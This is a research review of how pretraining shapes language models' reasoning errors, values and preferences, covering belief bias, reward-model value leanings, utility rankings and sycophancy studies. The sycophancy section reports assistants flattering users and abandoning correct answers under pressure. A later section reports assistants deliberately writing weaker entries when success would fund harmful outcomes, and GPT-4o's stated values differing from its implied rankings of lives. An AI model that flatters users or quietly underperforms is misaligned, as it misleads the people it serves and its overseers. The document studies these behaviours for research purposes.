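Researchers can also track a habit through training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this with Olmo 3 7B in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They gave the model 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", then put each request into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. After instruction training, the model picked the monarch every time when asked directly and in 93 per cent of the situations.

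The base model had a robust favourite for 9.8 per cent of the requests, and the final version for 12.6 per cent. Vo and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets most of these preferences. Choosing the monarch isn't a reasoning error, but the same method would work for belief bias. An experimenter could test every stage of Olmo 3 on the same syllogisms, correcting for favourite answers, to see when the bias first appears.

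### Three explanations

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways pretraining could produce belief bias. The model may copy the bad inferences of the people who wrote its text, or people and models may both learn to rely on how believable a conclusion is because doing so usually helps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues offer another explanation, that a model trained to predict text leans towards common text even when the task calls for something rare.

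Copying errors and preferring common text are easy to confuse because both depend on what people have written, but only copying requires that the writers made the error. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' easier tasks, the model had to complete a sentence that began "If puddles are bigger than seas". The logical completion is that seas are smaller than puddles, but people far more often write that seas are bigger, because it is true. A model that preferred the common sentence would fail this test without copying an error from anyone.

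Believability can help a reasoner whose logic is unreliable. Suppose 800 of 1,000 arguments with believable conclusions are valid, and a reasoner judges the logic correctly 70 per cent of the time. It will judge 240 of the valid arguments and 140 of the invalid ones to be invalid. A believable argument that looks invalid is therefore valid 63 per cent of the time, so the reasoner does best to ignore its own logic and accept the conclusion. If it judged the logic correctly 95 per cent of the time, only 40 valid arguments would look invalid, against 190 invalid ones, and it should trust its logic. The belief bias of such a reasoner would disappear as its logic improved.

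There is some evidence from inside models for a shortcut of this kind. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues, who traced the parts of a model that handle syllogisms. They found that models learn reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with knowledge about the world. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) notes that researchers have also found the bias across several rules of propositional logic, as well as in syllogisms. A general reliance on plausibility would easily explain that breadth, while copying would explain it only if people make all these mistakes in writing often enough for a model to learn them.

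The explanations make different predictions, although none of them is strict.

| Question | Copied from erring writers | Preference for common text | Shared shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will models make errors that people don't? | No | Yes, when the right answer is unusual text | Sometimes, when a model's limits differ from ours |
| Which human errors will models lack? | Those that writers rarely make or usually correct | Those where the right answer is the common text | Those that come from limits models don't share |
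| What happens as models grow? | They match human error rates more closely | Errors shrink as models rely more on the question | Errors shrink once models can follow the logic |
| Does a prompt that implies a careful author help? | Yes | Only if it changes which answer is common | Only if it makes the model reason better |

More than one of these explanations could be true, even of the same mistake. For example, if many people write "10 cents" as the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, that wrong answer is both a copied error and a common string.

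### Errors that people don't make

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for tasks that are easy for people but require unusual text. When they asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a string, it answered 30 both for a string of 30 letters and for one of 29. The number 30 appears in text much more often than 29.

"Embers of Autoregression" reports the same preference for probable text in simple ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. It also did well with a shift of 13 places, which is popular online, and badly with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer, although a person who can do one can do the other. In one case it decoded a remark about something not being planned from the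 beginning as a warning about the apocalypse.

So prediction creates errors of its own, and a model's human-like mistakes need not be copied from people. The preference for common text may even explain some well-known human-like errors. One of Binz and Schulz's puzzles describes Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second can't be more likely, but GPT-3 chose it, as most people do. Feminism fits Linda's description much better than banking does, so a model that favoured the most likely continuation might choose the second option even if it had never read an example of a person making this mistake.

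McCoy and colleagues tested assistants rather than base models and left the effects of instruction training for later work. They argued that prediction probably matters more because it makes up much more of the training. The models' sensitivity to rare text fits that argument, since it would be odd for instruction training to make a model worse at counting to 29 than to 30.

GPT-3 also made mistakes that seem unlike human ones. In a puzzle where 15 per cent of a city's cabs are blue and 85 per cent are green, Binz and Schulz asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, and GPT-3 answered 20 per cent. They also changed the bat-and-ball puzzle so that the bat costs a dollar more than the bat, which makes no sense, and GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. I think only the cab answer is clearly unlike a person's, because a hasty reader might well miss the second "bat".

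### Human errors that models lack

GPT-3 avoided some common human reasoning errors, so it did not copy all of them. People who try the cab puzzle in its original form usually ignore how many cabs of each colour there are, but GPT-3 took this into account and came close to the right answer. It also solved Wason's card puzzle, which most people get wrong, and showed only three of the six biases that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky found in choices between gambles.

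A model can avoid a human error by copying human text, as the card puzzle shows. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards as A, K, 4 and 7, GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7. When they listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. Its training text probably included the usual version of the puzzle with its solution. People who write about a famous puzzle normally explain the answer, so a model that copies them will get that puzzle right even if it can't reason about it.

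This explanation works less well for biases that people don't discuss as puzzles. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3 showed several effects from human psychology, including priming, but not anchoring. In Kraishan's newer models, anchoring was the only one of six biases that ran in the human direction. If models simply absorbed anchoring from human text, GPT-3 should have shown it too. However, the two experiments used different questions, and the newer models had much more post-training.

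The reversed biases are even harder to explain by copying. If 70 people in 100 prefer the option framed as a gain, a model that matched them would prefer it too, and a weaker model might show no preference, but neither would prefer the other option. Something else must have reversed the preference in Kraishan's models. Post-training is an obvious candidate, especially if it taught the models to look out for well-known biases and they overcorrect, but Kraishan didn't test this.

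### Model size

The TruthfulQA results fit the prediction that larger models copy common errors more faithfully. They also isolate the effect of model size better than the other results, because the models within each family differed mainly in scale and had not been trained as assistants.

The evidence that human-like reasoning errors are copied from human text is mixed. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 61 problems based on the erotetic theory of reasoning, a formal theory that predicts which fallacies people commit. The share of human-like fallacies rose from 18 per cent in GPT-3 to 33 in GPT-3.5 and 34 in GPT-4. The paper attributes the rise to thought patterns in human-produced training data. But OpenAI also changed its post-training between these models, and almost all of the increase came with GPT-3.5.

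*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) later used software to generate new problems from the same theory, so models could not have memorized the answers. It found a significant correlation between a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and the errors that the theory predicts. Ratings reflect post-training as well as model size, so this result has the same weakness.

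Belief bias doesn't keep growing as models become more capable. The strongest models in the 2025 syllogism study had almost none, which is hard to explain if models copy the bias from human text, unless post-training removed it. Bini and colleagues likewise found that larger assistants answered more questions about beliefs correctly.

The four Llama models in the syllogism study show no steady trend.

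| Model | Correct when logic and intuition agree | Correct when they conflict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62.0% | 41.2% | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6% | 57.7% | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |

Under the shared-shortcut account, belief bias should first grow with a model's ability and then shrink. A very weak model may process sentences too poorly for believability to influence its answers. A better one can distinguish believable conclusions from unbelievable ones before it can follow the logic, and a very good one can do both. The very small gaps in the strongest assistants fit the last stage, but the Llama results are too irregular to confirm the whole pattern. Lampinen and colleagues also found that larger models were more accurate overall but did not necessarily show weaker effects of content.

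I think the results on model size are much stronger evidence that models copy popular falsehoods from human text than that they copy reasoning errors. People state superstitions outright, so a model that better predicts what people write will repeat them more often. But a model that gets better at predicting text may also get better at logic, which works against any faulty shortcut it has learned.

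### Prompts that imply a careful author

Lin and colleagues came close to testing what happens when the text implies a careful author. They gave the largest GPT-3 model a "helpful" prompt, which encouraged true answers, and a "harmful" one, which encouraged false answers.

Changing the prompt greatly affected how often the model said something false, but barely changed how often its answers were both true and informative. Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" as true, since it asserts nothing false. With the helpful prompt, 58 per cent of the answers were true but only 21 per cent were both true and informative, so 37 per cent were true but uninformative. The person they tested gave true and informative answers 87 per cent of the time.

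The prompt therefore made GPT-3's answers more cautious but no better informed. This is some evidence against the idea that the model had learned the right answers but gave wrong ones because it was imitating mistaken people. It isn't conclusive, because a cautious author may also decline to answer, and GPT-3 may not have learned many of the answers.

The reasoning results give more support to the idea that context matters. Lampinen and colleagues report that on the questions about puddles and seas, a few worked examples took Chinchilla from strongly biased answers to nearly perfect ones. A simple instruction also reduced the bias considerably. Chinchilla is a base model, so it must have been able to do this logic already or to learn it from the examples, and its bias was not a fixed limit on what it could do. On the harder tasks, however, examples improved accuracy only slightly and didn't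 remove the effect of content.

Worked examples and instructions also explain the task, so these results don't isolate the effect of the implied author. A cleaner test would compare a model's answers to the same syllogism in a logic textbook and in a careless forum post.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites two studies relevant to such a test. Joshi and colleagues found that a model's truthfulness depends on the personas in its pretraining text, and Li and colleagues found that when sources conflict, models tend to follow the more formal one. Both studies suggest that models use signs of who is writing. But they concern facts rather than reasoning, and neither shows that a model with belief bias would stop showing it when continuing a textbook.

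### Changing the training text

Krestnikov's own experiment tests copying more directly by putting the errors into the training text. The main corpus had 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The errors were random in one version, while in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each version, then compared the probability they gave to the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched the frequencies in the text would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability.

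With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent. With a consistent false rule, it gave 48.8 per cent, just under half, mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. In a related experiment with larger models (up to about 3 billion parameters), the correct solution again had a small advantage over random errors and none over a consistent rule. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on the main corpus, even when the errors were random.

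When they wrote their own solutions to test problems, the 86-million-parameter models were also right more often after training with random errors (52.8 per cent) than after training with the false rule (35.5 per cent).

The more common a consistent error was in the corpus, the more often models rated it above the correct solution. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, models did this in 72 per cent of comparisons. When 80 per cent followed it, they did so in 90 per cent. The loss would lead us to expect this, and it agrees with Kulveit's point that a model can predict a systematic error efficiently by running the process behind it.

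Many human reasoning errors are systematic in this sense. People who accept an argument because they like its conclusion are following a rule, and a model could learn that rule from text with enough examples. But Krestnikov found one exception, in which a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and the rest was correct. The model then preferred the right answer 55.6 per cent of the time. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model will adopt an error, and Krestnikov hasn't tested any explanation of what else does.

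A computer generated these errors, and nobody holds beliefs about multiplication that would tempt them to follow the false rules. The experiment therefore shows that prediction can pass on a systematic mistake, but not that belief bias spread this way. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining a model on different corpora to find the source of its biases, but judged it too expensive. No published experiment seems to have done this for human reasoning errors.

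Such an experiment could compare a model trained on the original corpus with one trained on a copy that leaves out passages in which people endorse invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If models copy belief bias from writers who make this error, the bias should be weaker in the second model. If it comes from using believability as a shortcut for judging validity, or from a preference for common sentences, it should be about as strong in both, because the edited corpus would still be full of true statements and sound arguments for them. A third model could be trained on a corpus in which believable conclusions are no more likely to be valid than unbelievable ones, but true sentences are just as common. Believability would then be useless as a clue to validity, so any remaining bias would have to come from the preference for common sentences.

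## Do pretrained models hold values or only know about them?

Psychologists can identify a reasoning error by comparing it with the correct answer, but values have no correct answer to compare them with. When a base model continues "the greatest thing in the world is" with "love", it may rank love above other things, or it may only be predicting what people write. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to check whether the model ranks options by that value without being prompted to, and whether the ranking holds when the prompt is reworded or when following it means giving up something else. Many studies of models' values tested finished assistants, so post-training may explain their results.

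### What base models know about morality

Base models know a lot about morality. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five concerns inside seven base models and their assistant versions. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity on short scenarios about it and subtracted the average for scenarios about other things. They checked the patterns against Reddit posts that people had sorted by moral concern. The base models already distinguished all five concerns.

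Models learn these distinctions early. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) followed a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, through its first 36,000 training steps. By step 1,000, probes could tell apart sentences that differed in one morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted". By about step 5,000, they could also detect moral meaning that depended on context. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that the same model's layout of moral concepts formed around that time and that later training strengthened it. We would expect this under all three views of what prediction transmits, since such distinctions help a model predict text.

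### Moral judgements without labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used an algorithm to obtain moral judgements from four base models without showing them any correct answers. In a typical item, the model reads a description of feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, followed by the claim that this was clearly wrong, and labels the claim "True" or "False".

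1. It gives a few items random labels.
2. It proposes a label for another item, or a new label for an old one.
3. It scores the whole set by how well the base model can predict each label from all the others, with a penalty for contradictions.
4. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

On a sample of 2,024 everyday moral judgements, each model's labels matched those of human crowdworkers at least 81 per cent of the time. That was better than the assistant versions of the same models did when simply asked. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had barely beaten chance with an ordinary prompt.

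A second test covered several kinds of moral reasoning. For commonsense judgements, the algorithm raised accuracy from 65 to 86 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 67 to 96 per cent in Mistral 7B. It helped much less with utilitarian judgements about which of two events is more pleasant, raising both models' accuracy from about 50 to 60 per cent.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities. That seems right, but an ability to reason about morality is a form of knowledge. They scored the labels by agreement with crowdworkers, and someone who rejected the crowdworkers' moral views could get the same score by predicting their answers. The same algorithm also works for checking mathematics and guessing an author's gender from a writing sample, and success at guessing gender isn't evidence that a model values one gender.

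The result supports Wentworth's 2020 guess that a system trained only on prediction might represent human values in a simple form. The algorithm searched for whichever labelling was easiest to predict, with no instruction to look for morality, and found one close to human moral opinion. Developers can use such knowledge. Alizadeh and colleagues trained a reward model on labels of this kind and used it to train an assistant, which beat an assistant trained with human labels in 71.7 per cent of comparisons. But in that experiment, it was reinforcement learning that made the assistant act on the knowledge.

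### Love and freedom

The best evidence that pretraining makes models favor some values over others comes from reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model and train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. If those choices alone determined the reward model's values, its values would be the same whichever language model it was built from.

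Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the choice of pretrained model affects the values of a reward model built on it. In earlier work, they had used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had built two reward models with the same preference data, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

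The new paper compares how ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of human concern. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", while communion covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love". The prompts were 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The main comparison used 263 word rankings for each model and prompt, or 142,020 in all.

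When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families overlap a great deal. For two bell-shaped distributions that far apart, a random draw from the one with the larger mean is higher than a random draw from the other about 61 per cent of the time.

The full vocabulary gives a more concrete picture. These are the average numbers of agency and communion words among each family's ten highest-scoring answers.

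| Reward models based on | Communion words in top ten | Agency words in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5.00 | 0 |
| Llama | 3.67 | 2.33 |

Even the Llama-based models have more communion words than agency words in their top ten, so they lean towards agency only in comparison with Gemma. Christian and colleagues didn't give people the same 54 questions, so we can't tell which family is closer to human opinion.

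The questions about the worst thing help check whether the rankings reflect values or just word frequency. A model that ranked "love" highly only because the word is common would also rank it highly as the worst thing. Instead, the pattern reversed for the worst thing, with Gemma-based models ranking agency words higher. The result is less clear for some other values. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both the best and the worst thing, and Gemma-based models did the same with loyalty and sanctity words. That looks more like a general tendency to favour certain words than a judgement about what is good.

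### Tracing the difference to pretraining

A reward model inherits the effects of both pretraining and post-training from its language model. To separate the two, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. Both the assistant versions and the versions that had only been pretrained differed in the same direction as the reward models. This is the study's direct test of base models, and it covers only two small ones.

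They also found a way to describe the whole difference between two language models as if it were a reward. In the standard theory of training with a reward model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows with its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. The formula also works backwards. If we treat Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities shows which answers an imaginary reward would have favoured.

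The plain ratio gives too much weight to rare words. If the probability of "Freedom" rises from 5 per cent to 40 per cent, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.1. A gibberish word that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores 6.9, although both models would almost never write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "Freedom" a score of 0.47 and the gibberish a score near zero.

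Researchers compared the assistant versions of three Gemma models with those of seven Llama models, pairing each Gemma with each Llama. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap mostly grew with model size. Part of that growth could be because larger models concentrate more probability on their most likely answer, and the score gives more weight to probable words.

### How long the difference lasts

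Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and data. One run used about 77,000 human preferences and lasted 9,578 steps. The difference between the two models was largest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for "marriages" and "families". The rankings then settled, but a gap remained.

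In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from another source, it took roughly 100,000 to overcome most of the difference between Gemma and Llama. The source of the preferences mattered little. But a third model, Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, and its difference from Llama persisted even with the most data. Two reward models by other developers also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Those developers had used a method that deliberately preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its lean as well.

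These runs began with assistant versions, so they can't show by themselves that pretraining caused the lasting difference. But together with the probabilities in the pretrained models, they are good evidence that pretraining gives models a leaning that ordinary preference training only partly removes.

The same results count against the idea that models simply inherit human values. People wrote most of the text used to train Llama, Gemma and Qwen, yet the three models favor different values. If human text passed on one set of values, the models should agree. The differences may come from how each company chose its text, filtered it or trained on it. Meta has not published Llama's pretraining corpus, so outside researchers can't check which of these matters.

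It is also unclear how far this lean counts as a value. Consistency is part of what a value requires, and the lean held across 54 wordings. But every prompt was a direct request for the best or worst thing, and no answer required the model to give anything up. Most importantly, ranking words is different from acting on a value. A reward model only scores answers, but developers use those scores to train assistants, so its lean could affect how the assistants behave. Still, we can't infer from a high score for "freedom" how the model would score advice to someone deciding whether to leave a job to look after a parent.

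### Opinion surveys of base models

A more obvious way to find out what a model values is to give it an opinion survey. Santurkar and colleagues created OpinionQA for this in 2023. It combines questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans with the answers that different groups gave, so an experimenter can compare a model's answers with those of, say, Democrats and Republicans.

A base model may not give usable answers to such questions. If it always picked the first option, for example, it would support a tax in one version of a question and oppose it when the options were reversed, so its answers would not be preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first trained three base models to answer OpinionQA questions with the number of an option, a step that the rest of the experiment required.

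When Liu and colleagues trained models on answers drawn equally from two groups, most of the models showed no strong preference for either group. This is weak evidence that pretraining gave them no strong political lean. Such a lean might have shown up in the results, but training on balanced answers also teaches a model to be balanced.

Surveys of assistants have a related weakness. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argued that cultural surveys of models are unreliable. Christian and colleagues cite it as one side of an unresolved dispute about how stable models' preferences are. For base models, measuring the probability of ordinary words seems more promising than asking for the letter of a multiple-choice answer, because their training data contains far more sentences about love and freedom than answer sheets.

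### Coherent preferences in assistants

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that the preferences of larger models are far too coherent to be random. All the models they tested were assistants. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and had each model choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled the answers repeatedly.

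They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a number on the bell curve into a probability. If x has a utility of 1.5, y has 0.5 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. If a single ranking of this kind fits all the choices, the preferences are coherent.

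The fit improved with model size. The largest assistants' preferences were also contradictory (x over y, y over z and z over x) in less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples, compared with the 25 per cent that random choices would produce. GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues changed the wording, the labels on the options or the language of the question.

This is good evidence that the rankings are stable across rewording, but weaker evidence that the models hold values, because knowledge can be coherent too. A model that had learned how most people rank kayaks, poverty and asteroid strikes would produce a consistent ranking without preferring anything itself. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the rankings guide other decisions by asking questions that required a written answer, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked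 option more than 60 per cent of the time. But these questions also asked for a preference, so they are a weak test of whether the rankings guide other kinds of decisions.

Some of GPT-4o's preferences are hard to explain as knowledge of public opinion. Its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. The model's stated values can therefore differ from how it ranks outcomes.

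Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options because some models always answer "A" or always answer "B" when they have no clear preference. Averaging turns this into a 50–50 split, which they interpret as indifference. They support this by showing that the averaged answers fit a single ranking better. However, a base model that always picked the first option would also look indifferent between all outcomes, when it might not be responding to the questions at all. Experimenters who use this method on base models first need to show that the models can answer such questions.

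### When rankings don't guide behaviour

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the pairwise choices with seven assistants. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, so the stated preferences were coherent.

Next, they asked each assistant to write something for a competition, such as an essay or a grant proposal. They told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the assistant's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

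| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A call to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The second row shows that the assistants could have written better entries, but they did not do so when it could bring about an outcome they preferred. Their stated rankings therefore fail the standard of acting on a value without being prompted to.

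The assistants did, however, write worse entries when success would fund something harmful, even though nobody asked them to object. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained models to avoid. So how well an assistant works seems to depend on values that developers trained for, but not on its own rankings of outcomes.

The failure may not extend to every kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman note that Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also criticizes Utility Engineering's reliance on stated preferences, and cites a finding that the preferences revealed by models' choices are only moderately coherent. None of this work settles what base models would do. A base model given the competition prompt might continue with the competition's rules instead of an essay.

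### Agreeing with the user

A model that holds an opinion should give the same answer whoever is asking. Researchers have tested this because assistants are often sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. In the usual test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks a question about politics, philosophy or AI research with two possible answers. If the prompts include equal numbers of users on each side, a model with steady opinions will agree with the user half the time.

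Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models and reported the opposite result in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7 per cent of the time and davinci-002 53.5 per cent. Adding "I believe the best answer is" to the prompt, as a commenter suggested, changed the figures to 56.7 and 52.6 per cent. Some of OpenAI's instruction-trained models were strongly sycophantic.

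Newer base models fall in between. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three kinds of test on three open model families before and after post-training.

| Model family | Shares the user's opinion | Gives up a correct answer under pressure | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% → 91.7% | 65.9% → 42.6% | 41.2% → 74.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% → 93.5% | 78.4% → 67.9% | 52.9% → 86.8% |
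| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% → 93.5% | 59.0% → 45.7% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

Each cell gives the figure for the base model first, then the figure for the finished assistant. A base model that agrees about 71.5 per cent of the time behaves as if it copied the user's opinion in 43 per cent of cases and ignored it in the rest.

These results may differ from those for OpenAI's base models partly because the methods differed. Yang and colleagues had another model judge the written answers and dropped the unclear ones, while nostalgebraist compared the probabilities of the two options. The newer models may also have been trained on many chatbot conversations, and Olmo 3's developers deliberately included instruction data in mid-training. Exposure to chatbot conversations can't explain the result of Perez and colleagues, who tested their models before such transcripts were common on the web.

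OpenAI's older base models don't necessarily have opinions, either. A model that always picked the first option would also agree with about half of the users. A base model that agrees with the user may have learned that people who talk to each other often share opinions. If a base model contains many characters, its answer depends on which character it predicts the second speaker to be.

### Deferring to experts and giving in to objections

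In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain some of the conflict between earlier studies by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. They inserted a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before some questions and varied who made it.

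They also measured how far a claim moves a model separately from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.2. The right answer leads by ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If a claim leaves both at 0.4, it has moved the model by 1.10 and removed the lead. A model that started with 0.9 and 0.02 has a lead of 3.81 and would keep its answer after the same shift. Counting only changed answers would make the second model look less influenced, when it was only more confident to begin with.

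Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. A good predictor should give professors' claims more weight because professors are right more often than people who usually get things wrong, so this deference need not be flattery. When someone objected to a model's answer without giving a reason or another answer, base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave in more often than its base model did.

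This doesn't necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues, whose base models often gave up correct answers. The objections in that study became stronger over four rounds and included justifications and citations, so a model could treat them as evidence. Giving in to a bare objection is better evidence of a wish to please, and base models seldom did so. Their slight tendency to agree may still matter during preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that this training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are over-represented among the base model's highly rewarded outputs.

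The last column in Yang and colleagues' table comes closest to testing a base model's values without direct questions about them. The prompts were mostly requests for advice and stories from Reddit users whom other readers had found to be in the wrong. The judge checked whether the reply comforted the writer, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. Every reply had to balance honesty against sparing the writer's feelings, though no prompt included a question about which matters more. The base models protected the writer's feelings much less than the assistants did. Even so, a base model may be predicting the reply of a typical forum user, who can be blunt.

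### Whose values the text contains

If a base model picks up values from text, the people who write most have the most influence. Suppose that 80 people in a village of 100 think that children should house their ageing parents, but the 20 who disagree each write six times as much. The minority then produces 60 per cent of the text, and a model that matched the text would favour the minority view.

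English-speaking writers have a similar advantage in most corpora. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that English-centred corpora push models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. They add that this bias may persist in models trained on several languages.

Tests of moral knowledge can share the bias of the text models learn from. Alizadeh and colleagues used two main collections, and the researchers who built one of them hired English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain to write the scenarios, then removed those on which raters disagreed. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict these people's judgments when they agree, but not how it handles questions that divide them or how well it would predict raters in Lagos or Jakarta.

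However, researchers need to measure a model's values instead of inferring them from the nationality of the people who wrote its training text. GPT-4o's choices implied a bias against American lives, even though Americans write a large share of the English text on the web and simple imitation might lead us to expect the opposite. GPT-4o is an assistant, and its post-training may have overcorrected for a pro-American bias.

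Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked outcomes very similarly in all seven languages they tried. If the model simply held the values of whoever writes in the language of the prompt, its rankings should have differed between Arabic and French. Either pretraining had merged the values of the different language communities, or post-training had given the model the same character in every language. Repeating the test on a base model, with prompts that it can continue naturally, would help to decide between these explanations.

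Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' preferences resemble each other more, and suggest that overlapping pretraining text is the reason. This finding and the growing gap between "Love" and "Freedom" could both be true, although the first sounds like a single inheritance and the second seems to conflict with it. Almost any model will rank a fall in poverty above an asteroid strike, and a list with many such outcomes will make models look alike even if they disagree about which good thing is best.

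A single model can also express very different values. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant, answer as various American politicians. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its rankings as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its rankings as Donald Trump. Most of the assistants had similar political preferences when they answered as themselves, so the default character expresses only some of the values the model has learned about.

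The period of a text matters for the same reason. A newspaper from 1950 and a blog from 2020 may disagree about whether a mother should go out to work, and the date helps a model predict which opinion will follow. An experimenter could give a base model the same letter to an advice column with different dates and compare the replies. If the advice changes with the date, the model has learned how values differ between periods. To find out which period's values the model expresses by default, the experimenter would have to remove the date and any old-fashioned wording that reveals it.

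## Does changing the training text change how models behave?

If models pick up dispositions from human text, models trained on different text should behave differently. Researchers can test this by training several models in the same way and changing only part of the text. This is a more direct test than comparing Llama with Gemma, which also differ in design and training. Krestnikov used this method to study false rules of multiplication, and several groups have now used it to study good and bad conduct. But most of these groups changed how the text portrays AI, and a model could respond to that without picking up any values from people.

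### Labelling and removing harmful text

In an early attempt, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues kept undesirable text in the corpus but labelled text as "good" or "bad", so the model learned to predict each kind after its label. When prompted with the "good" label, the model produced offensive language far less often. These were small models with simple aims. The model had also learned to write the offensive text, and the "bad" label could still bring it out, so in that respect it was more like a base model with many characters than one with a single, improved disposition.

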